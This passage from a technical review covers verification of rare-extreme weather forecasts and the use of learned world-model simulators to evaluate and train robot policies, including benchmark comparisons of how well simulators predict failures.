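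The drawback is that nobody archived these forecasts before the outcome, and developers may have tuned the model on the same years. This is a serious problem for learned models, which are usually trained on past years. In *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026) tested models on 178 past tropical cyclones and chose the years according to each model's training period.

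### An event that happens on 2% of days

Many users want a yes or no: will it freeze, will the river flood? For such events the usual score is the Brier score. If $p_n$ is the forecast probability on day $n$, and $o_n$ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not,

$$\text{Brier score} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}(p_n - o_n)^2$$

Lower is better. The Brier skill score compares it with a reference forecast in the usual way.

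Suppose a flood happens on 20 days out of 1,000. A forecaster who always says "no flood" is right 98% of the time and has a Brier score of 0.02. Climatology, which gives a probability of 2% every day, scores 0.02 × 0.98 = 0.0196. The forecaster's skill relative to climatology is therefore 1 − 0.02/0.0196, or about −0.02.

Suppose a real forecast gives a 30% chance of a flood on 40 of the days, and floods follow on 12 of them. On the other 960 days it gives a 0.83% chance, and floods follow on eight. The forecast's Brier score is 0.0163. If the town issues a warning on each of the 40 days, it will catch 12 floods, miss eight and raise 28 false alarms.

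| Forecast | Days right | Floods caught (hit rate) | Dry days with a warning (false alarm rate) | Brier skill score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "It never happens" | 98% | 0% | 0% | −0.02 |
| Warning at 30% | 96.4% | 60% | 2.9% | 0.17 |

The useful forecast is right on fewer days than the useless one. The false alarm rate also understates how often the town's warnings were wrong. It is only about 3% because it divides the 28 false alarms by all 980 dry days, but 28 of the 40 warnings, or 70%, were false. Forecasters call that second figure the false alarm *ratio*, which is easy to confuse with the rate.

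The ROC curve plots the hit rate against the false alarm rate for every possible warning threshold. The area under it is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a forecast that perfectly separates flood days from dry ones. The curve depends only on how the forecast ranks the days, so halving every probability would leave it unchanged, although the Brier skill score would fall from 0.17 to 0.12.

A reliability diagram shows this second kind of fault. The forecaster groups the days by stated probability and plots how often the event followed in each group. The invented forecast is perfect by this measure, since floods followed 30% of its 30% forecasts. But with only 40 such days, luck alone could easily have produced anything from 16% to 44%, so checking forecasts of rare events this way takes many days of data.

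### Judging forecasts by the disasters

*Forecaster's Dilemma* (Lerch, Thorarinsdottir and colleagues, 2015) shows why asking who predicted a catastrophe is a bad way to choose a forecaster. If forecasts are scored only when a disaster follows, the best strategy is to predict disaster every time.

They demonstrate it with a simulation. Each outcome is the sum of a predictable part, with variance 1/3, and an unpredictable part, with variance 2/3. One forecaster knows the predictable part exactly and reports it, which is the best anyone can do. An "extremist" also knows it but always adds 2.5.

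| Mean squared error | All outcomes | Highest 5% of outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Best possible forecast | 0.67 | 2.12 |
| Extremist | 6.96 | 1.61 |

This happens because luck usually contributes a lot to extreme outcomes. When the outcome is 2, the predictable part averages only a third of that, 0.67. The best forecast is then 1.33 too low on average, while the extremist's forecast, which averages 3.17, is only 1.17 too high. The effect disappears when outcomes are highly predictable, because luck then contributes little.

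Sorting cases by what was *forecast* does no such harm, which is why the reliability diagram is safe. To concentrate on extremes without discarding the quiet days, Lerch and colleagues recommend calculating the CRPS only above a threshold $r$, but averaging it over every case:

$$\int_{r}^{\infty} \left(F(x) - \mathbf{1}[x \ge y]\right)^2 dx$$

This score penalizes any probability placed above $r$, even on a day when nothing extreme happens. The best forecast gets 0.018 and the extremist gets 0.575. However, a forecast that leaves out the predictable part gets 0.019, so it takes many cases to distinguish a forecaster with real knowledge of extremes from one with none.

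The dilemma is central to a current argument about learned weather models. Zhang and colleagues reported in 2026 that these models underestimate record-breaking heat, cold and wind, and that ECMWF's physics model does better. Biegert and colleagues compared the single high-resolution forecast from ECMWF's physics model with three learned models for 2022. The table shows their results for the physics model and Aurora, pooled over lead times of one to ten days.

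| Type of record | Physics: records missed | Physics: alarms that were false | Aurora: records missed | Aurora: alarms that were false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heat | 47% | 65% | 73% | 29% |
| Cold | 49% | 46% | 65% | 22% |
| Wind | 62% | 62% | 90% | 36% |

The physics model generally came first when the models were scored only on the records that were broken. It came last at longer lead times on a squared-error score that also counted false alarms, but that score penalizes a false alarm three times as heavily as a miss of the same size. Biegert and colleagues separated calibration from information and found that the models' forecasts contained roughly the same amount of information about coming records. The models differed mainly in how readily they predicted one. Training explains much of this difference, because a network that minimizes squared error learns to predict the average of the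 possible outcomes, which is rarely a record.

Comparing ensembles is fairer because they all give probabilities. Wessel and colleagues found that 39–45% of heat records in 2022 lay above every member of ECMWF's physics ensemble, against 9–17% for WeatherNext 2. That count again includes only records that happened. A statistically corrected version of the physics ensemble did just as well, at 9–16%, but partly by overstating the chance of records. Only 72 records fell for every 100 that its probabilities implied, compared with 97 for WeatherNext 2. On the Brier score, which covers all days, WeatherNext 2 had a skill of 24% over the raw physics ensemble at three days, compared with 14% for the corrected ensemble.

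Van Velthoven and colleagues also found that learned ensembles beat the physics ensemble on heat and cold records, though their advantage on wind shrank for the most extreme cases. The study had to use the physics ensemble as the reference forecast because climatology gives a record a probability of zero. Both ensemble comparisons cover only 2022, and a single year is a limited sample of rare events. *WP-MIP* (2026), a plan for comparing weather models, acknowledges the same limitation in its own test period.

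### Storms removed from the training data

A record for one place and month may be ordinary weather somewhere else. It is harder to test whether a learned model can forecast weather more extreme than anything in its training data. Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?* by removing the strong storms from the training data.

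The researchers used ERA5 data from 1979 to 2015 and FourCastNet, a learned model that takes little compute to train. They removed from one training set every moment at which the pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hPa, since stronger cyclones have lower pressure at their centres. This removed roughly all Category 3 to 5 cyclones and a quarter of the data. For a control set, they removed the same amount of data at random but kept the strong storms. They made two other sets by removing the strong storms of only one ocean basin, either the Western Pacific or the North Atlantic. The full data served as the fifth set, and they trained five networks on each set.

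Sun and colleagues tested the networks on 20 Category 5 cyclones from 2018 to 2023, all below 970 hPa. Networks trained on strong storms forecast them fairly well, but made them somewhat too weak. In forecasts from networks trained without strong storms, cyclones intensified until they approached 988 hPa, then almost stopped strengthening and barely got below 980. When started from a storm already stronger than that, these networks forecast that it would weaken. A few runs did reach 970 hPa, but only because the simulation had become unstable.

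The control networks did as well as those trained on the full data, so the smaller training set did not cause the problem. The networks trained without strong storms matched the others on global weather, weaker cyclones and the paths of the Category 5 storms, so routine verification would have missed the problem. Similarly, Singh's walking-robot simulators were trained on recordings without falls and then failed to predict falls.

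Networks trained without one basin's strong storms could still forecast them there to some extent, apparently by learning from storms in other basins. In the Western Pacific, such networks matched the network trained on all the storms in three of 13 cases. Training on deep low-pressure systems outside the tropics did not help, probably because different physics drives them.

FourCastNet is an older model that makes single forecasts, so the result may not apply to every newer system. Later work partly supports the result. In April 2024, about 60 mm of rain fell around Dubai in 12 hours, nearly twice the local maximum in the training data, and GraphCast and ECMWF's AIFS both forecast more than 50 mm five days ahead. In *Predicting regional gray swans via translocation* (2026), Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues suspected that the models had learned from similar storms elsewhere. They tested this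 by training GraphCast further on data in which rainfall from such storms outside Dubai never exceeded 30 mm. Its forecast for Dubai dropped to just over 30 mm, while its global scores hardly changed.

This shows that GraphCast depends on distant storms. It is weaker evidence that the model can't extrapolate, because the altered data, besides leaving out heavy rain, taught the network that storms of this type never bring it. *Generated storm lifecycles fill the rare-event tail of short rainfall records* (2026) suggests that a learned model can extrapolate. Its rainfall generator, trained without the most extreme storms, produced storms beyond the range of its training data. But producing such storms is easier than forecasting which real storm will become one.

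Newer models have trained on strong cyclones, but their forecasts are still uneven. Chalumeau and colleagues found that FGN, the model behind WeatherNext 2, predicted the storm's position better than ECMWF's physics ensemble for about 90% of 41 cyclones in 2025, but underestimated peak winds. Part of the cause may be its ERA5 training data, which also understate cyclone winds. More suitable data seem to help. *Operational tropical cyclone forecasting with AI* describes WeatherNext Cyclones, a Google system that also trained on a dedicated cyclone database and forecast intensity better than specialized regional models.

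### When successive forecasts disagree

The checks above all need an outcome, but forecasters can also compare successive forecasts of the same day without waiting for one. If Monday's ensemble has a hurricane landing somewhere in Texas at the weekend, Tuesday's should narrow down where. If Tuesday's ensemble has it landing in Florida, which no member suggested on Monday, at least one of the ensembles misrepresented the uncertainty. Forecasters call this jumpiness. Richardson measures it by the difference between the two full ensembles, not just between their averages. ECMWF's forecasts for Hurricane Laura in 2020 were unusually jumpy, while those of other centres were not, which suggests a fault in ECMWF's system rather than an unpredictable storm.

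Forecasts should change somewhat from day to day, because each new one uses new observations. If a centre's probabilities are calibrated and use everything it knows, today's probability should equal the average of tomorrow's possible probabilities, weighted by how likely each is. For example, a 30% chance of landfall could become 60% (with probability 0.4) or 10% (with probability 0.6), which still average 30%. Well-calibrated forecasts can therefore change a lot, but the average change should not be predictable. If 30% forecasts average only 20% the next day, either the earlier or the later forecasts are badly calibrated.

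Consistency is weak evidence of accuracy, because a biased model can be wrong in the same way every day. Forecasters can also create consistency by hand. Hurricane forecasters, for example, tend to move their official track only part of the way towards a new model run, in case the next run jumps back.

### What each practice guards against

| Practice | Guards against |
|---|---|
| Archiving every forecast before the outcome | Dropping or revising the bad ones |
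| Scoring rivals on the same dates | Giving one system easier weather |
| Comparing with a reference forecast | Mistaking 98% accuracy for skill |
| Using independent observations as well as analyses | Errors that the forecast and the analysis share |
| Running reforecasts | Having too few cases from the current model |
| Plotting reliability | Probabilities that rank days well but are too high or too low |
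| Scoring rare events over all days | Rewarding false alarms |
| Removing the strongest events from training, then testing on them (so far only in research) | Good average scores that hide a failure on unseen extremes |
| Comparing successive forecasts | Faults that are visible before the outcome, though not steady bias |

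## What changes when the agent reacts to the simulator's errors?

When a policy acts on a simulator's predictions, one wrong prediction changes the policy's next action and, through that action, every later state. Weather forecasting doesn't have this problem, because a forecast has no effect on the weather. The policy also changes over time because developers keep training it, sometimes in the same simulator they use to evaluate it.

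### Feedback can shrink an error or amplify it

Suppose a policy steers a cart along a painted line. At each step it sees how far the cart is from the line and orders a correction of exactly that size. (Both carts in this example are invented.)

The first cart responds to commands immediately, but its simulator wrongly adds 1 cm of drift to the right at every step. If a tester replays recorded commands, the simulated cart is 15 cm off after 15 steps and 100 cm off after 100. In closed loop, the policy corrects the drift as it appears, so the simulated cart is never more than 1 cm from the line.

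The second cart carries out each command two steps late, and its simulator leaves out the delay. If the cart starts at rest and each recorded command is at most 1 cm, the simulated cart is never more than two commands ahead of the real one, so the open-loop error stays within 2 cm at any depth. In closed loop, a simulated cart that starts 1 cm off the line returns to it in one step. The real cart doesn't move for the first two steps, so the policy issues the same correction three times. The real cart then overshoots by 2 cm, swings back to 4 cm on the side where it started, and reaches 7 cm on the other side by step 14, with each swing larger than the last.

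| Fault in the simulator | Open-loop error after 15 steps | Closed-loop error after 15 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Adds a drift of 1 cm per step | 15 cm | 1 cm |
| Leaves out a two-step delay | at most 2 cm | 7 cm |

The first result follows from how feedback treats old errors. If an offset $x$ becomes $ax$ when nobody steers, and the policy subtracts $\kappa x$, then each step multiplies an old error by

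$$a \;\text{ in open loop, but by }\; a - \kappa \;\text{ in closed loop.}$$

For the first cart, $a$ and $\kappa$ are both 1, so only the latest centimetre of error remains. Feedback can also stop errors from growing in a simulator of an unstable system. With $a = 1.05$, an error grows about 130-fold over 100 steps without steering, but with $\kappa = 0.5$ it shrinks by almost half at every step. This works only if the simulator correctly predicts the effect of a correction, including its timing, which the second simulator gets wrong.

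Control engineers have long known both effects. *Robust Performance*, a chapter of Åström and Murray's textbook *Feedback Systems*, compares two systems that respond almost identically to the same input, although one has two extra lags of a fortieth of a second. Only one of them is stable under feedback. The chapter also describes two systems that behave completely differently without feedback, one settling and the other growing without limit, but almost identically with it. JuliaControl's *When are two systems similar?* reworks the first pair and shows that it would be hard to tell from noisy measurements which system had produced them. Cutting the strength of the feedback to a fifth makes the unstable system stable. A simulator that is good enough for a policy that reacts weakly to what it observes can therefore be badly wrong for one that reacts strongly.

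Open-loop accuracy is still useful. *Token-World* (2026) describes a robot simulator that was more accurate than *Ctrl-World* on replayed actions, and its closed-loop success rates also correlated more strongly with the reference rates (0.794 against 0.583). But this compares only two simulators, and *GE-Sim 2.0* (2026) argues that accurate replay alone is not enough for a policy simulator, because small errors in an image or a contact can change what the policy does next.

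Closing the loop can also make a test less realistic. *Do Better Imagined Rollouts Mean Better Robot Control?* (2026) compares four offline ways of ranking models that estimate a robot's state. The method that let the controller act on predicted states agreed least with the ranking in normal operation (a rank correlation of 0.743). On the real robot, new sensor readings keep correcting the estimate, but the rollout had no new readings. A closed-loop test is fair only if the policy receives information on the same schedule as in reality.

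### Accuracy on an old policy's data

A simulator learns from recordings of older policies or human operators, but a new policy visits a different mix of states. Suppose a simulator's one-step error, in total variation, is 0.001 in ordinary states and 0.5 when the gripper holds a cup by the rim. If the old policy held the rim 1% of the time, the simulator's average error on those recordings is about 0.006. If a new policy holds the rim 40% of the time, the same simulator's average error rises to about 0.2.

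The earlier bound on failure probability is depth times average error. At a depth of 20, the simulated and real failure rates of the old policy can differ by at most 0.12. For the new policy, the bound exceeds 1, so it is useless. Testing on held-out recordings doesn't help, because they also come from the old policy.

Even when a simulator is tested on the right states, the usual measure of accuracy may not reflect what matters for the task. Developers typically train a simulator to give a high probability, or likelihood, to what happened next, and then use it to find actions that earn a high reward. In *Objective Mismatch in Model-based Reinforcement Learning*, Lambert, Amos and colleagues (2020) named the gap between these goals objective mismatch. A likelihood score counts errors wherever they occur, but a small error as a robot arm grasps an object can matter more than a large one as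 it moves through empty space.

One study tested 1,000 simulators of a cart balancing a pole and 2,400 of a running robot called half-cheetah. Simulators that assigned a higher likelihood to recordings of expert behavior tended to lead to a higher reward. Likelihood and reward had no clear relationship when the data covered the whole range of states.

In a second experiment, Lambert and colleagues produced the mismatch deliberately. They took one good simulator of the cart and adjusted only its last layer, about 1% of its parameters, to lower the reward without lowering the likelihood. The reward fell from 176 to 98, while the likelihood on recorded data rose slightly. Along an expert run, the actions planned with the original and adjusted simulators looked similar except for a single peak.

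Lambert and colleagues found that weighting the training data towards states near the best behavior helped when data were scarce, but this remedy requires knowing the best behavior in advance. Simulators trained too close to that behavior also did worse, because the controller sometimes strayed into states for which they had no data. A later survey by Wei, Lambert and colleagues (2023), *A Unified View on Solving Objective Mismatch in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, confirms that predictive accuracy often does not correlate with the quality of the chosen actions.

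### Training a policy inside the simulator

Training adds a more serious problem because it reinforces whatever behavior scores well in the simulator, even if the high score comes only from a simulator error. Suppose 100 policies all really succeed half the time, and the simulator's estimate for each has a random error with a standard deviation of 5 percentage points. The expected error is zero for a policy chosen beforehand, but the policy with the highest simulated score will appear to succeed about 62.5% of the time, or about 69% if there are 10,000 candidates. Training tries far more variations than that, and it can also steer a policy into states where the errors are larger.

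*Coupled Local and Global World Models for Efficient First Order RL* (2026) reports that a humanoid robot's policy learned to move its hand into a lifting pose, and the simulated box then teleported into its grasp. The researchers ran this policy on the real robot and trained the simulator further on the recordings, which corrected the fault.

Singh's audit of the ANYmal D simulator includes the most detailed experiments on this. He built a physics model of the robot by hand to test policies in. The original developers' policy fell in only one of 80 episodes there, so the model at least allowed a good policy to walk.

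He first trained policies in three simulators he had built from the released recording, which contains no falls. These policies fell in at most 0.2% of simulated episodes, but in all 80 episodes in the physics model. Yet they earned more reward in simulation (3.8 to 5.1) than a policy trained in the published simulator (2.1), and that policy fell in only 10% of its physics episodes. His three simulators lacked the published one's penalty for disagreement, which may explain part of the difference in reward.

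The failed policies' simulated states and commands were 6.6 to 7.9 times further from the recorded data than those of the developers' policy, compared with 1.9 times for the policy trained in the published simulator. Only 12.8% of the walking speeds and turning rates used in training were close to any in the recording. Two policies trained on the same data with the disagreement penalty also failed; one stood still and the other fell in every episode.

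Singh then changed the published simulator in small steps by training copies of it a little further on data from his physics model. He wanted to find out when policies trained in these copies would stop walking and whether any check could predict it. He scored the policies by how well they followed walking commands. The developers' policy scores 0.94 on this measure and standing still scores 0.07. Counting falls would have been misleading, because in an earlier test the policies from two badly damaged simulators never moved and so never fell.

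All 18 copies predicted the physics model better than the original at one and eight steps, yet 13 of them failed, meaning that most of the policies they produced scored below 0.15. Twenty small updates to the network at the original learning rate were enough to cause failure. The three copies with the lowest eight-step error were among those that failed.

Only two of the 18 copies had a lower error than the original at 100 steps, so long-range errors might explain some of the failures. But the simulators' 100-step error was barely correlated with how well their policies walked (0.16, with a margin of error that includes zero). Singh doesn't know why simulators that were more accurate at short range had policies that walked worse.

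A closed-loop check ranked the original simulator and its 18 copies by walking much better than the eight-step error did, which ranked them partly in reverse. Singh ran the developers' policy, which he knew could walk, inside each simulator and measured how well it followed commands and how much the simulator's five heads disagreed. The correlation with walking was 0.84 for disagreement (counting less as better) and 0.79 for command-following.

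This check may work less well in other settings. All 19 simulators descend from the one in which the developers' policy was trained, so the check may measure little more than how much each one differs from that original. A team building its first simulator may have no trusted policy to run. The policies in these experiments were also immature, and even the good ones often fell.

### Trained inside or only tested there

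A developer can use a simulator to test a policy trained elsewhere or to train a new one. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) note in *World Models for Robotic Manipulation* that a simulator may be useful for ranking policies but unsafe for optimizing them. A policy trained elsewhere can still run into the simulator's errors, but its training did not favor actions that trigger them.

*PlayWorld* (Yin, Mei and colleagues, 2026) uses a video simulator both to evaluate robot policies and to train them. In the evaluation, 18 policies learned from human demonstrations each ran 20 times on the real robot and 50 times in the simulator, and the simulated and real success rates had a correlation of 0.88. Further training inside the simulator raised policies' real success rates by up to 65%. In a simulator built only from demonstrations, the gains were smaller, training became unstable, and real success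 eventually fell.

Exploiting the simulator's errors doesn't always ruin a policy. Yin and colleagues saw some policies take nonsensical actions in the simulator and still work on the real robot, perhaps because the states that triggered those actions never occurred there. But with prolonged training, policies could keep improving in simulation while getting worse in reality. Yin and colleagues suggest using real-robot trials to decide when to stop training.

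Even a policy trained elsewhere loses some of its protection from the simulator's errors if a developer tries hundreds of versions in the simulator and keeps the best. A search for failures has the opposite bias, because it favours errors that look like failures. These errors are easier to catch, since the tester can replay a suspected failure on the real system.

### Simulators trained on success

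Recordings of successful behavior lack examples of failure. If the robot always did the same thing in the same situation, a simulator can also fit the data without learning that actions affect what happens.

Xu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models Dream of Success*, prove a simple version of this. Let $f(x, a)$ be any prediction of success from a situation $x$ and an action $a$, and suppose that every recorded action was $\pi(x)$. Then the predictor

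$$h(x) = f(x, \pi(x))$$

fits the recordings exactly as well, although it ignores the action. If the recorded arm always gripped the cup firmly, "the cup reaches the shelf" is as good a rule as "a firmly gripped cup reaches the shelf". The proof shows only that the data permit such a simulator. A real network may still learn about loose grips from related situations.

The bias can be strong. Xu and colleagues adapted *Ctrl-World* to a cup task using only successful demonstrations. They then ran altered versions of the actions on a real arm and gave the simulator 71 sequences that had failed. For 65 of them, the predicted images were closer to a success than to the failure. This measure probably exaggerates the problem, since in a separate set of 15 predictions, 13 counted as successes by this measure but human raters judged only 8 to be successes.

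The remedy was to train the simulator on failures that differ from a success in a known way. Xu and colleagues took successful runs, changed the actions from some point onwards, for example by loosening the grip, and recorded what the real arm did. After training on these runs, the simulator made success-like predictions for 10 of 30 new failures, compared with 27 of 30 for one trained further on successes alone. In simulated tasks, a model trained on such altered runs also separated success from failure much better than one trained on the same number of ordinary policy failures. This may be because each altered run matches a successful one up to the change.

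A model that predicts success less often is not necessarily better at telling failures from successes. On one set of tasks, a model predicted success for only 2.5% of the failures, but it also predicted failure for 99% of the successes, so it was predicting failure almost every time.

Yin and colleagues reduced the bias by letting a robot play with objects unsupervised, which produced many slips, collisions and missed grasps. A simulator trained on six hours of this play predicted successes about as well as one trained on six hours of human demonstrations, and it predicted missed grasps and slips better. Free play by human operators was also varied, but training on it gave the worst predictions of policy success, perhaps because people handle objects differently from the policies.

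### What carries over from weather forecasting

Testers can use reference forecasts here almost unchanged. They can check whether the simulator predicts a new policy's failure rate better than the assumption that the new policy will fail as often as the last one did.

The tester can also still score the simulator by depth, by running the policy many times in the simulator and in the real environment and comparing the share of runs that have failed by each depth. Comparing one simulated run with one real run step by step no longer works, because once the runs differ, the policy takes different actions in each, and the gap between their states at step 50 may be a poor guide to the risk of failure.

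A weather model's accuracy last winter is good evidence of its accuracy this winter because the weather does not adapt to the model. But a simulator's record with an old policy may no longer apply once developers train a new one, so they need some real runs of the new policy. Running a known policy in the simulator is a first check that takes less effort. If the new policy was trained in the simulator, its score there is not independent evidence, so that evidence has to come from real runs or a separately built simulator.

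Examples of failure also have to be collected deliberately. Unlike strong storms, which eventually enter the weather record whatever forecasters do, a robot's falls are recorded only if someone lets it fall.

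## How well do learned simulators foresee the failures of robots and vehicles?

Since 2025, several groups have run the same robot policies in a learned simulator and in a reference environment, either the real robot or a trusted stand-in. Most report how well the simulator ranked the policies, and it usually ranked them well. Fewer have checked whether the simulated robot fails in the same way as the real one, or how the agreement changes as rollouts get longer.

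### Rank, correlation and error

A simulator can rank policies well and still be badly wrong about how often they fail. Suppose a developer tests four policies in both places, with these invented results:

| Policy | Real success rate | Simulated success rate |
|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 50% |
| B | 60% | 30% |
| C | 55% | 35% |
| D | 20% | 10% |

The most common measure is the Pearson correlation, which is 1 when the simulated rates plotted against the real ones form a rising straight line. Here it is 0.98. The Spearman rank correlation depends only on the order of the policies, and it is 0.8 because the simulator ranks C above B.

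That is a harsh penalty for confusing two policies that are nearly equal. *Evaluating Gemini Robotics Policies in a Veo World Simulator* therefore also uses the mean maximum rank violation (MMRV), which weights each mistake by how much it matters. For each policy, the tester finds every other policy that the simulator places on the wrong side of it, takes the largest real gap in success rate among these, and averages the results over all policies. B and C are each on the wrong side of a policy 5 points away, and A and D have no violations, so

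$$\text{MMRV} = \frac{0 + 0.05 + 0.05 + 0}{4} = 0.025$$

where 0 is perfect. By this measure too the simulator looks good, although its success rates are too low by 22.5 points on average. The developer could use it to choose policy A but not to tell a customer how often A fails.

A high correlation is also easier to get when the policies differ widely. Almost any simulator can distinguish a policy that succeeds 90% of the time from one that succeeds 10% of the time, but developers often need to compare two versions whose success rates differ by only a few percentage points.

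### Eight seconds in the Veo simulator

Google DeepMind's robotics team compared its Veo-based simulator with more than 1,600 trials on real two-armed robots. Eight versions of a policy attempted five tasks, such as putting grapes into one compartment of a box, in 80 combinations of scene and instruction. Some instructions contained typing errors or were in another language. Each simulated episode lasted eight seconds, and people marked it as a success or a failure. The simulator ranked the eight versions accurately but underestimated how well each one performed.

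The team then edited the starting images to make the scenes less familiar and rebuilt the edited scenes with real objects. They added a coloured cloth, a small soft toy, a large soft toy, or a new object for the robot to pick up. For the strongest policy, the simulator correctly predicted that the toys would hurt performance least, the cloth more, and the new objects most. The correlation between predicted and real success rates was 0.86, with an MMRV of 0.06. With so few conditions, a correlation that high would arise by chance a few times in a hundred, so this result is encouraging but not conclusive. The simulator could also compare five policies under each kind of change. It had most trouble with new objects, because all five policies did poorly with them and differed little.

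The videos sometimes showed why a policy failed. Told to put a pink brush in a bowl, the robot reached for a banana, a more familiar object. The team also found unsafe behaviour in simulation, where the robot touched a person's hand on the way to a red block and closed a laptop while scissors were still lying on it. The real robot did the same when the team recreated the scene with props. To predict these mistakes, the simulator mainly had to show where the arm would go, rather than how an object slips or bends. The simulator still handles contact with small objects badly, according to the Veo study.

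These hazards were worth finding, but the study doesn't report a false-alarm rate, and a search inside the simulator can't reveal hazards the simulator misses.

### Longer rollouts and automatic judges

Watching thousands of generated videos takes a lot of human time, so other groups have used a vision-language model (VLM), which answers questions about images, to score them. Quevedo, Liang and Yang (2025) did this in *Evaluating Robot Policies in a World Model*, for a system they later named WorldGym. They checked it against LIBERO, a conventional physics simulator of a robot arm. Their learned simulator preserved the ranking of the policies, but it underrated those whose actions resembled its training data and overrated those whose actions did not.

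That combination can mislead a developer comparing an old policy with a new one. If both biases are 10 points, the new policy could be up to 20 points worse than the old one and still score higher in the simulator. This did not happen in WorldGym's own tests, but it could with policies that are closer in performance.

WorldGym has since become a standard test. *Video World Models Need Predictable Latents* (2026) uses it to compare five video simulators on 17 tasks, with three policies, ten starting images per task and 40 frames per rollout. The study correlates simulated success rates with real ones from another group's published trials, both across the 17 tasks for each policy and across all 51 pairs of policy and task. These correlations can be high simply because some tasks are harder than others. A simulator that had learned only that drawers are harder to open than blocks are to push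 would do fairly well, even if it couldn't distinguish one policy from another. The judge also sees only the first, middle and last frames, which may be enough to decide whether a task succeeded but often not why it failed.

*RoboWorld* (Jeon, Ye and colleagues, 2026) reports nearly perfect agreement between its simulator and real trials. The simulator ran eight policies from RoboArena, a public leaderboard built on trials with real robot arms, for 30 seconds at a time, starting from RoboArena's images. Over 4,186 rollouts, the Pearson correlation with the real leaderboard was 0.989 and the rank correlation 0.970. Swapping two neighbours in a ranking of eight lowers a perfect rank correlation to 0.976, so the simulated order was almost exactly right.

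Their scoring of the rollouts contributed to this. In a generated video, a cup can vanish from the gripper even though the policy made no mistake, and a judge who can only answer "success" or "failure" will count this as the policy's failure. Jeon and colleagues had their judge look for such glitches in the wrist-camera view and award 0 to 5 points for the progress visible from the fixed cameras. With success-or-failure scoring, the rank correlation fell to 0.922. Vanishing objects may also partly explain the low success rates in the Veo study, where human raters could only choose success or failure.

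Jeon and colleagues also changed how the simulator learns from its own predictions. Singh's walking-robot simulators predicted more accurately many steps ahead when he trained them on their own output. With video, though, once the generated image has drifted from the recording, the recorded action no longer fits it. For example, the gripper may close beside the cup in the generated image while the next recorded frame shows the cup in the gripper. In a small test with videos of a robot pushing objects, Jeon and colleagues found that simulators trained this way made plausible videos but followed the actions less closely. Their method lets the simulator's output drift only slightly and mixes in real frames.

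The agreement improved with more trials, presumably because errors in individual rollouts cancelled out. A simulator can therefore rank policies almost perfectly even when many of its rollouts are wrong. But a tester who wants to know whether a policy will drop a particular cup needs that one rollout to be right.

Jeon and colleagues also edited the starting images to look like a nuclear facility, a spacecraft and six other places where testing is difficult. The policies' scores in these settings correlated at 0.970 with the ordinary RoboArena leaderboard, so the new surroundings barely changed the simulated ranking. Nobody ran the policies in a real nuclear facility, so the result doesn't show that the ranking would be right there.

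*Interactive World Simulator for Robot Policy Training and Evaluation* has the longest rollouts. Its simulator generates video one frame at a time, at 15 frames per second, and the video stays stable for more than ten minutes, or over 9,000 frames. Its developers report a strong correlation between simulated and real performance across several tasks, including some with ropes and piles of objects. However, stability means only that the video still looks plausible after ten minutes, and a real robot might have produced a different scene.

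### Why and where policies fail

A simulator can predict a robot's success rate accurately and still be wrong about why the robot fails. For example, a robot might drop the cup in 30% of real runs but reach for the wrong cup in 30% of simulated runs. The success rates would match, but a developer who relied on the simulation would work on the robot's understanding of instructions when the problem is its grip.

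In *WorldFailBench*, Zhang, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested seven learned simulators for this kind of error. The results below are for one of their reference environments, RoboTwin, a conventional physics simulator of a two-armed robot. Using it let them repeat scenes exactly and run thousands of trials, but the figures measure agreement with another simulator, not with the physical world. Five policies attempted each of 20 tasks 50 times, for 5,000 runs. Experts labelled every failure as one of planning, such as choosing the wrong object, or of execution, such as dropping the right one, and recorded the stage of the task at which it happened.

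If a policy succeeds half the time, its success rates in two independent sets of 50 runs typically differ by about 10 percentage points by chance. A simulator could therefore disagree with the reference runs without being wrong. To find out how much of the disagreement was due to chance, Zhang and colleagues ran the policies in RoboTwin a second time from the same starting scenes, and scored the second set against the first as if it had come from a learned simulator. A perfect simulator would get roughly the same score as this rerun baseline.

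The first two columns of the next table show correlations across the five policies, averaged over tasks. The last column shows the average error in the percentage of runs that end in each of the two kinds of failure.

| | Correlation of success rates | Correlation of failures at each stage | Error in frequency of failure types |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboTwin, rerun | 0.942 | 0.903 | 6 points |
| DW05 | 0.597 | 0.052 | 16 |
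| GE-Sim 2.0 | 0.260 | −0.004 | 18 |
| Ctrl-World | 0.173 | 0.095 | 17 |
| A2World | 0.043 | −0.061 | 21 |
| BWM | 0.039 | 0.045 | 24 |
| Cosmos-Predict-2.5 | −0.083 | −0.046 | 34 |
| DreamDojo | −0.307 | −0.123 | 22 |

The best simulator, DW05, gave some indication of which policies succeed more often but almost none of where each one tends to fail. Chance can't explain this, because the rerun was subject to the same chance and scored 0.903. Simulations of one task, sorting blocks by size, could be very misleading. A policy called FastWAM failed to grasp the smallest block in 66% of the reference runs and failed while placing a block in 16%. In DreamDojo, the figures were 6% and 46%. Not every simulator made this error, since BWM matched the 66% exactly, but DreamDojo shifted the main problem from grasping to placing for all five policies.

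The rollouts were long enough for the policies to finish. Each could last up to 1.2 times as long as its reference run, and when Zhang and colleagues extended 3,500 failed rollouts to the task's time limit, only 17 succeeded.

The success-rate correlations here are far below the 0.989 in *RoboWorld*, but the two studies measured different things. Jeon and colleagues compared eight policies on scores averaged over many tasks and scenes. Zhang and colleagues calculated a separate correlation for each task, across five policies, three of which are the same model trained on different amounts of data. Their test is harder and closer to a developer's usual problem of choosing between similar versions. Zhang and colleagues also trained the simulators further on expert demonstrations, which presumably contain few failures, so simulators trained on more varied data might do better.

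### When a small change causes failure

Zhang and colleagues also tested whether simulators predict when a small change in the scene will make a policy fail. They moved, turned or resized one object in small steps and ran a policy ten times at each step in the reference environment. Two neighbouring steps counted as a candidate pair if their success rates differed by at least 30 percentage points. The team fixed a list of 60 such pairs, then remeasured each success rate with ten new runs because some of the original differences would have been luck.

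In one pair, the policy LingBot-VLA-v2 had to handle a bottle that was turned by −60° or −80° from its original position. It succeeded in all ten runs at −60° and in none at −80°. The seven simulators predicted the following:

| Predicted change from −60° to −80° | Number of simulators | Error in the size of the change |
|---|---|---|
| Success rises | 4 | more than 100 points |
| No change | 1 | 100 points |
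| Success falls by 20 points | 2 | 80 points |

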